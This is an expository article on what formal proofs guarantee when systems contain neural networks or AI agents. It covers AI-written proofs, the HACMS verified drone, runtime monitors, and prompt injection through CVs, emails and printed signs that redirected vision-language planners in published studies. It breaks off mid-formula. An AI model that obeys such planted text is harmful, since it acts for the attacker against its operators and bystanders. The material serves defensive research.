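# Neural networks and AI agents as attack surface inside formally verified systems

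## What proofs about software rule out, and why learned components escape them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish facts about software. Somebody writes down precisely what a program may and may not do (the formal specification), a person or another program writes a proof that the code obeys it, and a computer checks each step. A proof holds for every input the specification covers, whereas a test shows only how the code behaved on the inputs somebody tried. The method dates from the 1960s, but for most of its history it took so much expert labour that people verified only a few systems, including seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2026 language models began writing the proofs, and the labour required fell sharply.

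Developers have meanwhile been adding learned components to their software. A learned component, such as a neural network that recognises road signs, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions. Each structured request to run a function, such as sending an email or fetching a page, is a tool call. These components take in pictures, web pages and messages from strangers, so they add to the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker's input can influence a system. Whether proofs about the conventional code still protect a system that contains a learned component depends on what those proofs ruled out.

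### A service that returns positive numbers

Suppose an internet service receives two positive whole numbers and returns their sum. A strict specification would require the answer to be exactly a + b for every pair a and b, while a loose one would require only that the answer be positive. If P(x) is the program's output on input x, the loose specification is that P(x) > 0 for all x.

Testing cannot settle even the loose version. If each number takes up 64 bits, there are about 10^38 possible pairs, and no test run can cover more than a negligible share of them. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, so when the sum of two large positive numbers does not fit, the result can wrap round to a negative number. Tests with ordinary numbers would probably never reveal this. Anyone attempting the proof finds the problem at once, because "the machine's sum of a and b is positive"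 does not follow from "a and b are positive". The programmer has to add a size check to complete the proof.

The proof is a long chain of small steps, starting from a mathematical description of what each machine instruction does. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by a permitted rule. In Lean and Rocq, two widely used systems of this kind, the part that does the checking is called the kernel. Language models are useful here only because the kernel rejects their incorrect attempts, however many they produce.

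People still have to trust some things that the proof does not cover. The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for a security property to hold. For the adding service, it includes the checker, the description of the machine and the hardware. If the proof covers the source code but not the compiled program, the trusted computing base also includes the compiler and any underlying library code. People must also judge whether the specification is right, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement gives no protection. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, write that choosing specifications and models has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce.

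"Proved" always means proved relative to a trusted base, which includes the proof checker, and checkers can have bugs. Presentation slides from Lean (2026) describe the usual defence against a faulty kernel, which is to run several kernels written by different people and treat any disagreement as a sign of a bug in one of them. That August, a report on the security site Openwall (2026) described a forged proof that got past both Lean's kernel at its strictest setting and Nanoda, an independently written checker. The forgery needed hostile code running inside the checking process. That requirement limits the attack, but it isn't reassuring when the proofs come from AI agents that nobody supervises line by line. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented another Lean bug, since fixed, that made a few lines of nonsense appear on screen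 as a checked proof of the theorem. Bugs like these are rare, and they sit in a small program that many people inspect.

### Why one proof excludes attacks that nobody has listed

Defenders of ordinary software work from a list of known attacks. The oldest is the buffer overflow, in which a program reserves memory for a user's input but does not check its length, so the excess overwrites neighbouring memory and can change which instructions run next. Engineers responded by randomizing the addresses where code is loaded, and attackers then learned to combine fragments of the program's own code. The list keeps growing, and an attacker needs only one attack that the defender has missed.

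Specialists in formal verification have long argued that a proof escapes this race. Suppose the service provably satisfies "for all x, P(x) > 0", where P(x) is its response to input x. Suppose, for contradiction, that some input lets an attacker run arbitrary code on the machine. The attacker could then choose code that sends back zero, which the proof has excluded. So no input lets an attacker run arbitrary code. The specification doesn't mention memory, buffers or injected code, and whoever wrote it need not have heard of them. The argument requires only that the specification forbid at least one behaviour that the machine could otherwise produce. The proof therefore also covers attack techniques that nobody has invented yet.

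This is a strong result from a weak premise, but it covers little besides full takeover. Suppose an attacker cannot run code but can corrupt the sum. The strict specification forbids any wrong answer, so the proof rules out this attacker too. Under the loose one, the service can answer 7 to 2 + 2 without contradicting any theorem about it. Advocates extend the argument to such partial interference. They claim that if an attacker can overwrite stored data or distort a sensor reading, then either the data did not matter or the attacker can make the system do something forbidden. This extension is a plausible rule of thumb, not a deduction, and it is more reliable the more the specification forbids. The proof also does not cover effects outside the model. For example, a specification about answers does not limit how long each answer takes, and attackers have extracted secrets from timing alone.

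A proof about software can still hold when some of the system's components are learned. For example, a database might use a trained predictor to guess which records to keep in fast memory. An attacker who poisons the predictor's training data makes the database slower, but does not affect a proof that the database returns the right records *whatever the predictor outputs*. This argument does not extend to a learned component that must itself meet the specification, such as one that decides what a camera sees or what an email asks for. Nobody has a general method for proving in advance that such a component will not behave in ways its owners did not expect, and any unexpected behavior can then affect what the whole system does.

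### Proofs by the million lines

This matters because formal proofs, which almost no one could afford until recently, are becoming feasible for much more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reports a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes in widely used code by running it on random inputs, a technique called fuzzing.

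The team took its specifications from the fuzz tests that each OSS-Fuzz library already has. These small programs pass arbitrary bytes to the library, which is expected to handle them without failing. The team turned that expectation into a theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points. They show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, Rocq's kernel checked them, and the work took a few weeks.

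Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or some 33 lines of proof per instruction, according to a Russian news report (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). No human team would write a proof that long, and nobody will read it. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

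"Does not crash" is a loose specification, like "returns a positive number". An image library that decodes every photograph into a grey square satisfies it. But an attacker who could run arbitrary code could make the program crash, so the theorem rules out code execution through those 239 starting points, within the model. The project also tried stricter specifications. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. Claude also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. That account has to be tested against the Python people actually run. On more than 1.7 million random programs, the two agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

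The model covers only a single-threaded program that contains all its library code, has a fixed memory budget and runs under Linux on a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an open processor design with a clean instruction set that makes it easy to reason about, but most servers and phones use other designs. The theorem doesn't cover faults that arise when threads interfere, when a program loads libraries as it runs, or when hardware misbehaves. It also doesn't cover ways of calling a library that no fuzz test exercises. EconoTimes also notes that Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so the 123 are only the targets it did prove.

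The restriction to RISC-V already looks temporary. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86, the messier instruction set of most desktops and servers. Leip says the work targets compiled programs because this removes the compiler from the trusted computing base and lets one method serve code from many programming languages.

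Google DeepMind followed in November with a much stricter specification, on the instruction set that phones use. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents applied to libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol for encrypted messages. One agent, guided by humans, writes the specifications. Others search for proofs, and the framework accepts a proof only when Lean's kernel has checked it against the specification that the humans approved. Users would recognise the proved properties as security. For instance, someone who steals a phone's current keys cannot read earlier messages, and a conversation becomes private again some time after such a theft. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower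 figure of "over three million". The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and machine description, which a determined group of reviewers can read.

A check on older versions of Signal provides some evidence that the specification was strong enough to be meaningful. According to the press report that Schneier quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), the project took four weeks, and the older versions had known flaws that were repaired long ago. AlphaProof Code identified those flaws, and the proofs for those versions failed. It found no new flaws in the current version. The proof covers less than the headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns a small test program built around one-to-one messaging, not the whole of libsignal. The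 news report *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) among the exclusions.

### Bugs beside the proof

A verified system can still fail through conventional code, which is a separate problem from failures in AI components. A clear example is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent search the library for bugs over a weekend. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not learn that the code was supposed to be free of bugs and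 give up.

The agent ran sixteen fuzzers for about nineteen hours, completing 105,823,818 executions. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of the library that opens archive files, which no theorem covered. That part used a size written in the file without checking it and could exhaust the machine's memory. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program depends. The runtime belongs to the trusted computing base, the code that the proofs assume is correct.

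Both bugs have ordinary remedies. Developers can specify the archive reader and prove it correct. Proofs about compiled programs are good at catching faults like the runtime overflow, because they cover the runtime's instructions. On its own, the round-trip theorem also leaves a gap. It constrains the decompressor only on files made by the library's own compressor, and an attacker would send some other file. Lean's type system probably deserves much of the credit for the clean result, as the agent remarked in its assessment. These gaps shrink with enough proving effort, which became easy to obtain in 2026.

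### What proof cannot reach in a learned component

Two kinds of attack target the learned component directly. An adversarial input is crafted to make the component give a wrong output. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph slightly, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network mistakes one object for another. Prompt injection plants text in material a model reads, and the model then follows that text as an instruction. Both attacks can work even when the conventional code has no bugs. A proof that rules them out would have to overcome three obstacles, and progress on one does little to overcome the others.

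The most basic reason is that nobody can write the full specification. If the adding service is changed to accept a photograph of a handwritten sum and use a neural network to read the digits, the loose specification, that any answer is positive, can still be proved. A line of conventional code after the network can replace any answer that is not positive with an error message, so the proof holds for every possible network, trained or random. The strict specification would have to require that the answer be the sum of the numbers in the photograph, but there is no mathematical definition of which grids of pixels are photographs of a 7. Engineers train networks for this job because they cannot write that definition. An attacker can then submit a picture of 2 + 1 that the network reads as 2 + 7, and the service will reply 9. Because 9 is positive, the service still meets the specification that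 was proved. Tasks such as "summarise this email faithfully" or "do what the user wants" have the same problem, with more at stake.

Researchers can sometimes write a partial specification, for instance that small changes to one particular picture must not change its label, but proving it gets harder as the network grows. In a common type of network, each unit either passes a signal on or outputs zero, depending on the input. A proof about all inputs must in principle account for every combination of units being on and off, and n units allow up to 2^n combinations. For 300 units, that is about 10^90. Solvers rule out most combinations in bulk, and researchers have proved useful properties of networks of about that size, such as one for avoiding aircraft collisions. But large language models have billions of adjustable numbers, and their internal arithmetic includes operations that are harder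 to reason about than on-off units. The AI provers of 2026 may make it possible to prove properties of larger networks, as they expanded what could be proved about code, but somebody would still need to specify what to prove.

The way language models take in text creates a further difficulty. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparison with an older attack on SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a query, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will execute it. This attack, called SQL injection, was for years a leading cause of data leaks. Parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it, and the database works out the query's structure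 before filling the blank with the visitor's text as a plain value. The structure is therefore the same whatever the visitor types, a property that can be formally specified and proved.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection but has no equivalent fix. In David C's example, a recruiter's software asks a language model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can mark which part is which, or train the model to give some parts priority, and these measures lower the success rate of attacks. But the marks are also tokens, and how the model responds to them depends on its training, so any text placed in the sequence has some chance of acting as an instruction. Filters that look for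 known attack phrases are less effective, since an attacker can keep rephrasing. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has, and advises against using language models where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

A future model design might separate instructions from data, and the comparison with SQL injection doesn't rule that out. It does give reason to doubt that the models companies now deploy will be fixed the way SQL injection was. Even perfect separation would not supply the missing specification. A model that never follows instructions in a CV can still misjudge the CV, and an applicant can write one to exploit that.

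David C proposes treating the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. For example, an email assistant might have its owner's permission to read their mailbox and send messages. A stranger has neither permission but can email the owner. If text in that email steers the assistant into forwarding private messages, every permission check correctly succeeds, because the assistant was allowed to read those messages and send mail. In conventional software, a programmer can repair a confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf each request is made. A language model mixes the request and its origin together before it produces any output to check.

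David C therefore emphasizes conventional safeguards around the model, because it is possible to prove things about them. One is isolation, a guarantee that one component can affect another only through declared channels. Another is a runtime monitor, a trusted program outside the model that allows or refuses each action before it takes effect. David C takes a similar, simple rule from a public exchange between two developers, which is that a model should have no more privileges than a given party while it processes material from that party. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not forward the mailbox. It also could not do much else with that email, though acting on email is often the reason for having an assistant.

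Proofs about such safeguards can be sound even when the specification is loose, such as one that promises only that the answer will be positive. We can test how much the proofs protect a given system by listing its proved properties and letting an attacker supply any inputs that a real attacker could. If the attack breaks a listed property, the proof or its trusted base was at fault, as with Lean's runtime, and the repair is more verification. If the attack causes harm while every proved property still holds, more verification of the same properties cannot fix the problem.

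## A drone with proved isolation, and drones that obey printed signs

The best evidence that proofs can hold up against determined attackers comes from Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. It was a test vehicle in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether formally verified software could keep attackers out of real vehicles. The programme's engineers put a verified kernel underneath a camera system that they assumed attackers would control, and the attackers could not get from the camera system to the helicopter's controls. Researchers have since begun to build drones in which a neural network sets the course from camera images, and attackers can redirect some of these drones with a printed sign.

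### From takeover to rebuild

HACMS began with a red team, a group of professionals who attack a system on its owner's behalf. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. In 2013 the team took over the original software of the Little Bird helicopter. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, this took no more than an hour, and the team got in through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. DARPA's *HACMS* case study describes how the team then moved easily to the computer that controls flight. At that point the team could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it to any location, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*,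 by seL4's developers.

The Little Bird has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and keeps the aircraft in the air. The mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. Its original software was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux as one large program, so an attacker who got into any part of it could reach the rest.

The researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter with an open design, and Boeing's engineers then did most of the work on the helicopter. They first moved the old mission software, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running on seL4. The move alone made nothing safer, but it let them split the software into separate partitions connected by narrow channels. They then rewrote the most critical pieces, such as the ground-station link and the cryptography, in Ivory, a language that rules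 out memory errors. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux and expected it to have vulnerabilities.

### What seL4 guarantees

An operating system's kernel controls memory and decides which programs may use which devices. seL4 is a very small kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. Its developers proved that the code behaves only as its specification allows, and they extended the proof to the compiled program on one family of processors. According to Fisher and colleagues, the correctness proof took eleven person-years, compared with two for designing and writing the kernel.

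seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability is a token that names one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and lists what its holder may do with that object. The kernel stores the tokens, so programs cannot forge them, and a program without a capability for a block of memory has no way to refer to it.

Designers write a policy that lists the components and what each may do to the others. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved two theorems about suitable policies. Let W(A) be all the memory that the policy allows component A to change, including A's own memory and, if A may send messages to B, the place where B receives them. The integrity theorem is that if s is the state of memory before A runs and s′ the state afterwards, then s′(m) = s(m) for every location m outside W(A), even when A asks the kernel to do things for it.

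Under the authority confinement theorem, no component ever gains a power that the policy does not give it, however long the system runs. Integrity would be worth little without this, because a component could collect new capabilities over time and then write to memory that used to be out of reach. With both theorems, an engineer can read the policy and know the limits on every component for as long as the policy stays in force. The developers also proved that, under stricter conditions on the policy, a component gets no information about another unless the policy allows it.

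These theorems hold for every possible behaviour of the program in a partition, so they still apply if an attacker has replaced the program or if it is a neural network.

The running system must still match the policy. According to the seL4 white paper, the kernel guarantees security only if the system is configured correctly. A system like the drone's contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, so HACMS used a tool that turns a diagram of components and connections into the detailed configuration. The tool also generates a machine-checked proof that the configuration allows the connections in the diagram and no others.

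### Why a hostile camera could not steer

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains the security argument using the quadcopter, whose layout imitates the helicopter's. The mission computer had to satisfy four properties:

- The only ground-station commands that reach the flight computer are correctly authenticated ones.
- The cryptographic keys do not leak.
- The flight computer receives no additional messages.
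- Untrusted payload software cannot influence how the vehicle flies.

The designers assumed that an attacker might control the camera, its drivers, the software that processed its pictures and the WiFi link, so they put them all into one Linux partition. A separate cryptography component held the keys and checked every message from the ground, and only it could reach the driver for the cable to the flight computer. The Linux partition's only way out was a message channel to the cryptography component, which passed image data down to the ground station.

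All four properties follow from this layout. The camera software cannot leak the keys, because it can send messages to the cryptography component but cannot read that component's memory. Its commands and stray messages cannot reach the flight computer, because they would have to pass through a component that forwards only authenticated messages. The camera software therefore cannot influence flight, whatever it does.

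The argument depends on seL4 enforcing the layout, which its developers had proved, and on the cryptography component working correctly, which the designers assumed. Ivory prevents memory errors in that component, but a program written in Ivory can still have logic errors.

The red team then received root access (full administrator control) to the camera partition, as if it had already broken in. After six weeks it had not escaped from the partition or disturbed the vehicles' operation. In one test it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight. Fisher and colleagues report that the attack completely destroyed the vision software but everything needed for flight kept working.

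The Little Bird was tested in February 2017 on a flight around the hills near Mesa, Arizona. DARPA says two test pilots were aboard. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks. In one, a compromised device in the USB port injected a virus meant to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer. In the other, the attackers used altered camera software to try to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into airspace the testers had marked as forbidden. The attackers compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls. In its final report, the red team said it had found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components.

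A failed attack is usually weak evidence of security, since a better attacker might have succeeded. Here the theorems already covered better attackers, and the red team was useful mainly for checking the theorems' assumptions. It found no false assumption that it could exploit.

### What the builders left outside the proof

The builders stated their assumptions that the hardware worked, that nobody could break the encryption, and that attackers had no physical access, although the USB attack later relaxed the last one. They also excluded radio jamming. The theorem about reading does not cover timing leaks.

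The security argument had several gaps. The proof about the program that sets up the partitions at start-up covered a precise model of the program but not its code. The proofs about communication code covered only one of several kinds of channel. The final step from the theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was informal. The Little Bird's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof, which Cofer and colleagues accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Engineers could probably close many of these gaps in 2026, since proofs now cost less to produce.

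Unlike the others, one assumption concerns what the specification should be. Cofer and colleagues treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even a command to crash, because the designers of a military aircraft should not decide in advance what its operators may need. The system checks who sent a command and whether it is well formed, but not whether it is wise.

Widely used drone software accepts some commands that are valid but disastrous, such as releasing the parachute while the drone is climbing. To address this gap, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, added a runtime monitor that checks each command against rules about order, values and circumstances. The monitor can refuse any command that someone knows how to describe as dangerous. An attacker who controls the drone's operating system could route commands around the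 monitor, so they used seL4 to keep the network software in a separate partition from the monitor and the flight software. They tested the combination in simulation.

### Signs that redirect a planner

In HACMS, the camera was a payload and did not guide the flight. Many newer designs give the camera's images to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and let it plan the vehicle's next move. They do this because such a model might cope with situations that nobody programmed for, such as an emergency landing in an unfamiliar city. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports that six language models from six providers have already flown physical drones.

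Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues showed in *CHAI* (2025) that text in the scene can take over such a planner, which is prompt injection through the camera. The attacker in their threat model only has to put readable text where the camera will see it, for example on another car or on a rooftop that the attacker owns, and never touches the vehicle, its network or its software. They also assume that the attacker can query the same AI model beforehand and knows its task and standing instructions, but not its internal workings.

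The researchers tested four settings. In the landing task, a drone in trouble had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one, and the attacker wanted it to choose the crowded one. The driving task used DriveLM, a system that asks a model a series of questions about street images before choosing an action. The attacker might want a waiting car to move while people were crossing. In the tracking task, a system called CloudTrack looked for a particular police car from the air, and the attacker wanted it to pick a different car. The fourth setting used a small real robotic vehicle with an obstacle in front of it. The researchers printed the signs and checked whether the model ordered the vehicle forward.

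The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The paper's headline success rates are up to 95.5% in tracking, 81.8% in driving, 72.8% in landing and at least 87% on the robotic vehicle. The detailed results for tracking are slightly lower, averaging 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL. The table below shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

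| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Real robotic vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8–92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1–54.3% |

InternVL often gave the dangerous answer even without a sign, so the columns without a sign matter when interpreting its results. In driving, the sign raised its rate of dangerous answers by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was almost always right without a sign but usually wrong with one.

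Most of these tests scored single answers to single images. Burbano and colleagues also ran a flight simulation in which the view changed as the drone moved. The simulation had one clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the other one, after which it went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

On the robotic vehicle, GPT-4o's explanations show that it recognised the scene correctly but gave the sign more weight. It described the obstacle and mentioned the danger of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think that going forward was safe.

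### Plain notes and newer models

Burbano and colleagues tuned their signs to each model, and simpler signs often failed. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tried ordinary printed notes without tuning. They photographed a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, with a note beside the baskets, and asked three models to plan from the photographs. In 5,670 trials, including controls, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never produced the attacker's result. The rates cover only the plans, because no robot arm carried them out.

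Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked either, but those that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system worked in more than half of trials against GPT-4o and Gemini. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note. As in the robotic vehicle test, the models noticed the text and deferred to it.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models will fix this. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate mainly to its attending less to text in the scene, and doubt that it is any better at judging instructions. Burbano and colleagues suggest that their signs worked more reliably on new images with GPT-4o because it reads text better. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a test of twelve models for wearable cameras, found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model more resistant. These studies do not cover the strongest models of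 late 2026, whose rates could be quite different.

### Defences that have to read the signs

The simplest defence is to paint over all text in the image before it reaches the model. When Samarakoon and colleagues did this, no attack succeeded in 5,400 trials. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene was less reliable, reducing the attack success rate to 0.3% for Gemini but only to 6.7% for GPT-4o.

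A sorting robot may be able to work without reading text, but a vehicle on a public road has to obey some signs, including a temporary one held up by a road worker whom nobody registered in advance. Burbano and colleagues reject blanket filtering for this reason. They also doubt that vehicles could demand proof of identity from everyone who holds up a sign, since that works only where the trusted people are known.

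In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (April 2026), Chang, Xue and colleagues tested seven models on scenes containing either misleading text or a useful warning, such as a notice that paint was still wet. Filtering out all text blocked both kinds. Their alternative uses three model calls. The first lists the text and symbols in the scene, the second classifies them as legitimate constraints or attempts to change the task, and the third makes the plan. With this method, misleading text succeeded in about 3% of cases, and most models still followed more than 95% of the helpful cues. The weakest, a DeepSeek model, followed only 38% of them in one comparison.

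These are good results, but most come from image editing and household tasks. For driving and landing, the paper gives only individual examples. In one, a recreation of CHAI's rooftop scene, an unprotected Qwen model chose the roof with people on it, while the protected version chose the empty one. Three calls also take longer than one, which matters in a moving vehicle. The defence did much worse against invisible image changes that an attacker computed with full access to the model. Those attacks still succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases, though such precise changes are harder to make in a physical scene.

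A 3% attack success rate also protects differently from a theorem, because an attacker can keep trying. If each new sign had an independent 3% chance of working, an attacker who tried 23 signs would have about an even chance of success. Further attempts don't help against seL4's integrity theorem unless one of its assumptions is false. The judge in this defence is a language model, and nobody has a specification that it provably meets.

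### When flight depends on the picture

No published test has put a vision-language planner on the HACMS drone, so what would happen has to be inferred from the two designs, though the inference is fairly short.

The HACMS quadcopter's motor commands depended only on what the flight computer received from the ground and from its own sensors, so an attacker could change anything in the camera partition without affecting them. A drone that uses its camera to find a place to land needs its motor commands to depend on what the camera sees. Its designers have to declare a channel from the camera partition to the flight computer, and seL4 will pass along whatever is sent through it unchanged.

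The effect on the four properties depends on where the planner runs. If it runs in the camera partition and sends commands to the flight computer, untrusted software influences flight by design, and the fourth property is false. Engineers could instead move the planner into the trusted components and treat its commands as authorised. They could then restate the properties and prove them again, but the trusted computing base would include a neural network that nobody can specify.

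The planner could also run on the ground, receiving the video and sending commands over the normal encrypted link. All four proved properties would still hold exactly as written. The commands are authentic, the keys are safe, there are no extra messages, and the software in the camera partition is uncompromised. Yet a sign on a roof can still determine where the drone lands. The planner is a confused deputy, and the cryptography component correctly accepts its commands because they come from an authorised station.

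Isolation would still be valuable on such a drone. The red team of 2013 could do anything with the Little Bird, but someone holding a sign in front of an isolated planner cannot steal the keys, install software or shut down the flight computer. The attacker can only push the planner towards choices it can already make, and engineers can try to make those choices less dangerous.

The Little Bird already had a mild form of this problem. Its camera partition also handled camera-based navigation, so a compromised camera could send false data to the mission manager, which validated the data before using it. Such a check can reject a position that is malformed or physically impossible, but it is less likely to catch one that is plausible and wrong.

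### A verified controller that can take over

The Simplex design is a standard way to use a controller that engineers do not trust. *GURU* (2026) credits it to a 2001 paper by Sha and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to neural networks. In its description, a high-performance controller, which may be learned, normally runs the vehicle. A simple, safe controller serves as the backup, and a runtime monitor switches between them.

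The proof behind such a system can be short. Suppose the aircraft must stay within certain limits on position, height and speed. A state is recoverable if the safe controller, taking over at that moment, would keep the aircraft within those limits from then on. The monitor lets a command from the learned controller take effect only if the resulting state would be recoverable. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over. An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one and never leaves its limits.

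This reasoning holds whatever the learned controller does, provided that the monitor has accurate position readings and a good model of how the aircraft moves, including in wind. The monitor must also be isolated, so that nothing in the learned controller's partition can tamper with it.

HACMS built something similar in its last phase. Fisher and colleagues describe a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a defined area. The Little Bird stayed in its zone despite malware from a disloyal maintenance worker and a camera that arrived with malware installed. Such a geofence should work just as well against a planner that has read a malicious sign.

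How much this would help varies across CHAI's four settings. It would probably help the robotic vehicle a great deal, because a simple range sensor can detect an obstacle whatever is printed on it, and a safe controller can then brake. It could also stop a car from driving into pedestrians, provided that the sensor detects them, but it would not prevent a wrong turn onto a clear road. For the landing drone, a sensor that measures the shape of a surface might rule out the roof covered in debris. In aerial tracking it would do almost nothing, because a drone that follows the wrong car can stay within every limit on height, speed and position.

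*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) moves the idea from control to perception, so that a safety component can interpret the scene alongside the learned one. This helps when simple measurements are enough to settle a question, such as whether something solid lies ahead, but they aren't enough for many of the questions that people want a vision-language model to answer.

Suppose there are two flat, empty roofs inside the geofence, with equally gentle approaches. The attacker owns one, has put up a sign, and is waiting to take the drone. Both landings pass only through recoverable states, so the monitor has to permit both. To refuse the attacker's roof, it would need a formal specification of which roof the operator would want, and nobody has one.

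The safe controller cannot make the choice either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes that the safe controller does not have to match the learned controller's abilities, only maintain or restore safety by simple means. A car can often do that by stopping, but a drone with an almost empty battery has to land somewhere, so a roof must still be picked after the switch to the safe controller.

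Operators could approve a list of landing sites before take-off and let the planner choose only from that list. Engineers can specify and prove "the drone lands only at an approved site", and a sign could then at worst redirect the drone from one approved site to another. This rule is sensible for a delivery route but less useful in an emergency over an unfamiliar city, where there may be no approved site within reach.

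## A collision-avoidance network that has a formal specification

Engineers can describe some of flight software's jobs exactly, including collision avoidance, even though nobody can formally specify which roof a drone's operator would want. ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft, and researchers have built a prototype of it from neural networks. The prototype is the strongest counterexample to the view that formal proof cannot cover learned components, because its networks are small and people can write down much of what they should do.

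The designers first computed the best advice for a huge number of situations by conventional optimisation and stored the answers in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified flight hardware. A set of networks trained to imitate the table needs less than 3 megabytes.

### Five measurements in, five scores out

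The system takes seven inputs. Five are measurements: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction θ to it, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds, v_own and v_int. The other two are the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude and the system's previous advice. The designers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations.

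Each network takes the five measurements and produces a score for each of five options. These are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units, and each unit applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

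One property that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network should never respond with "clear of conflict". In symbols, the property is

y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

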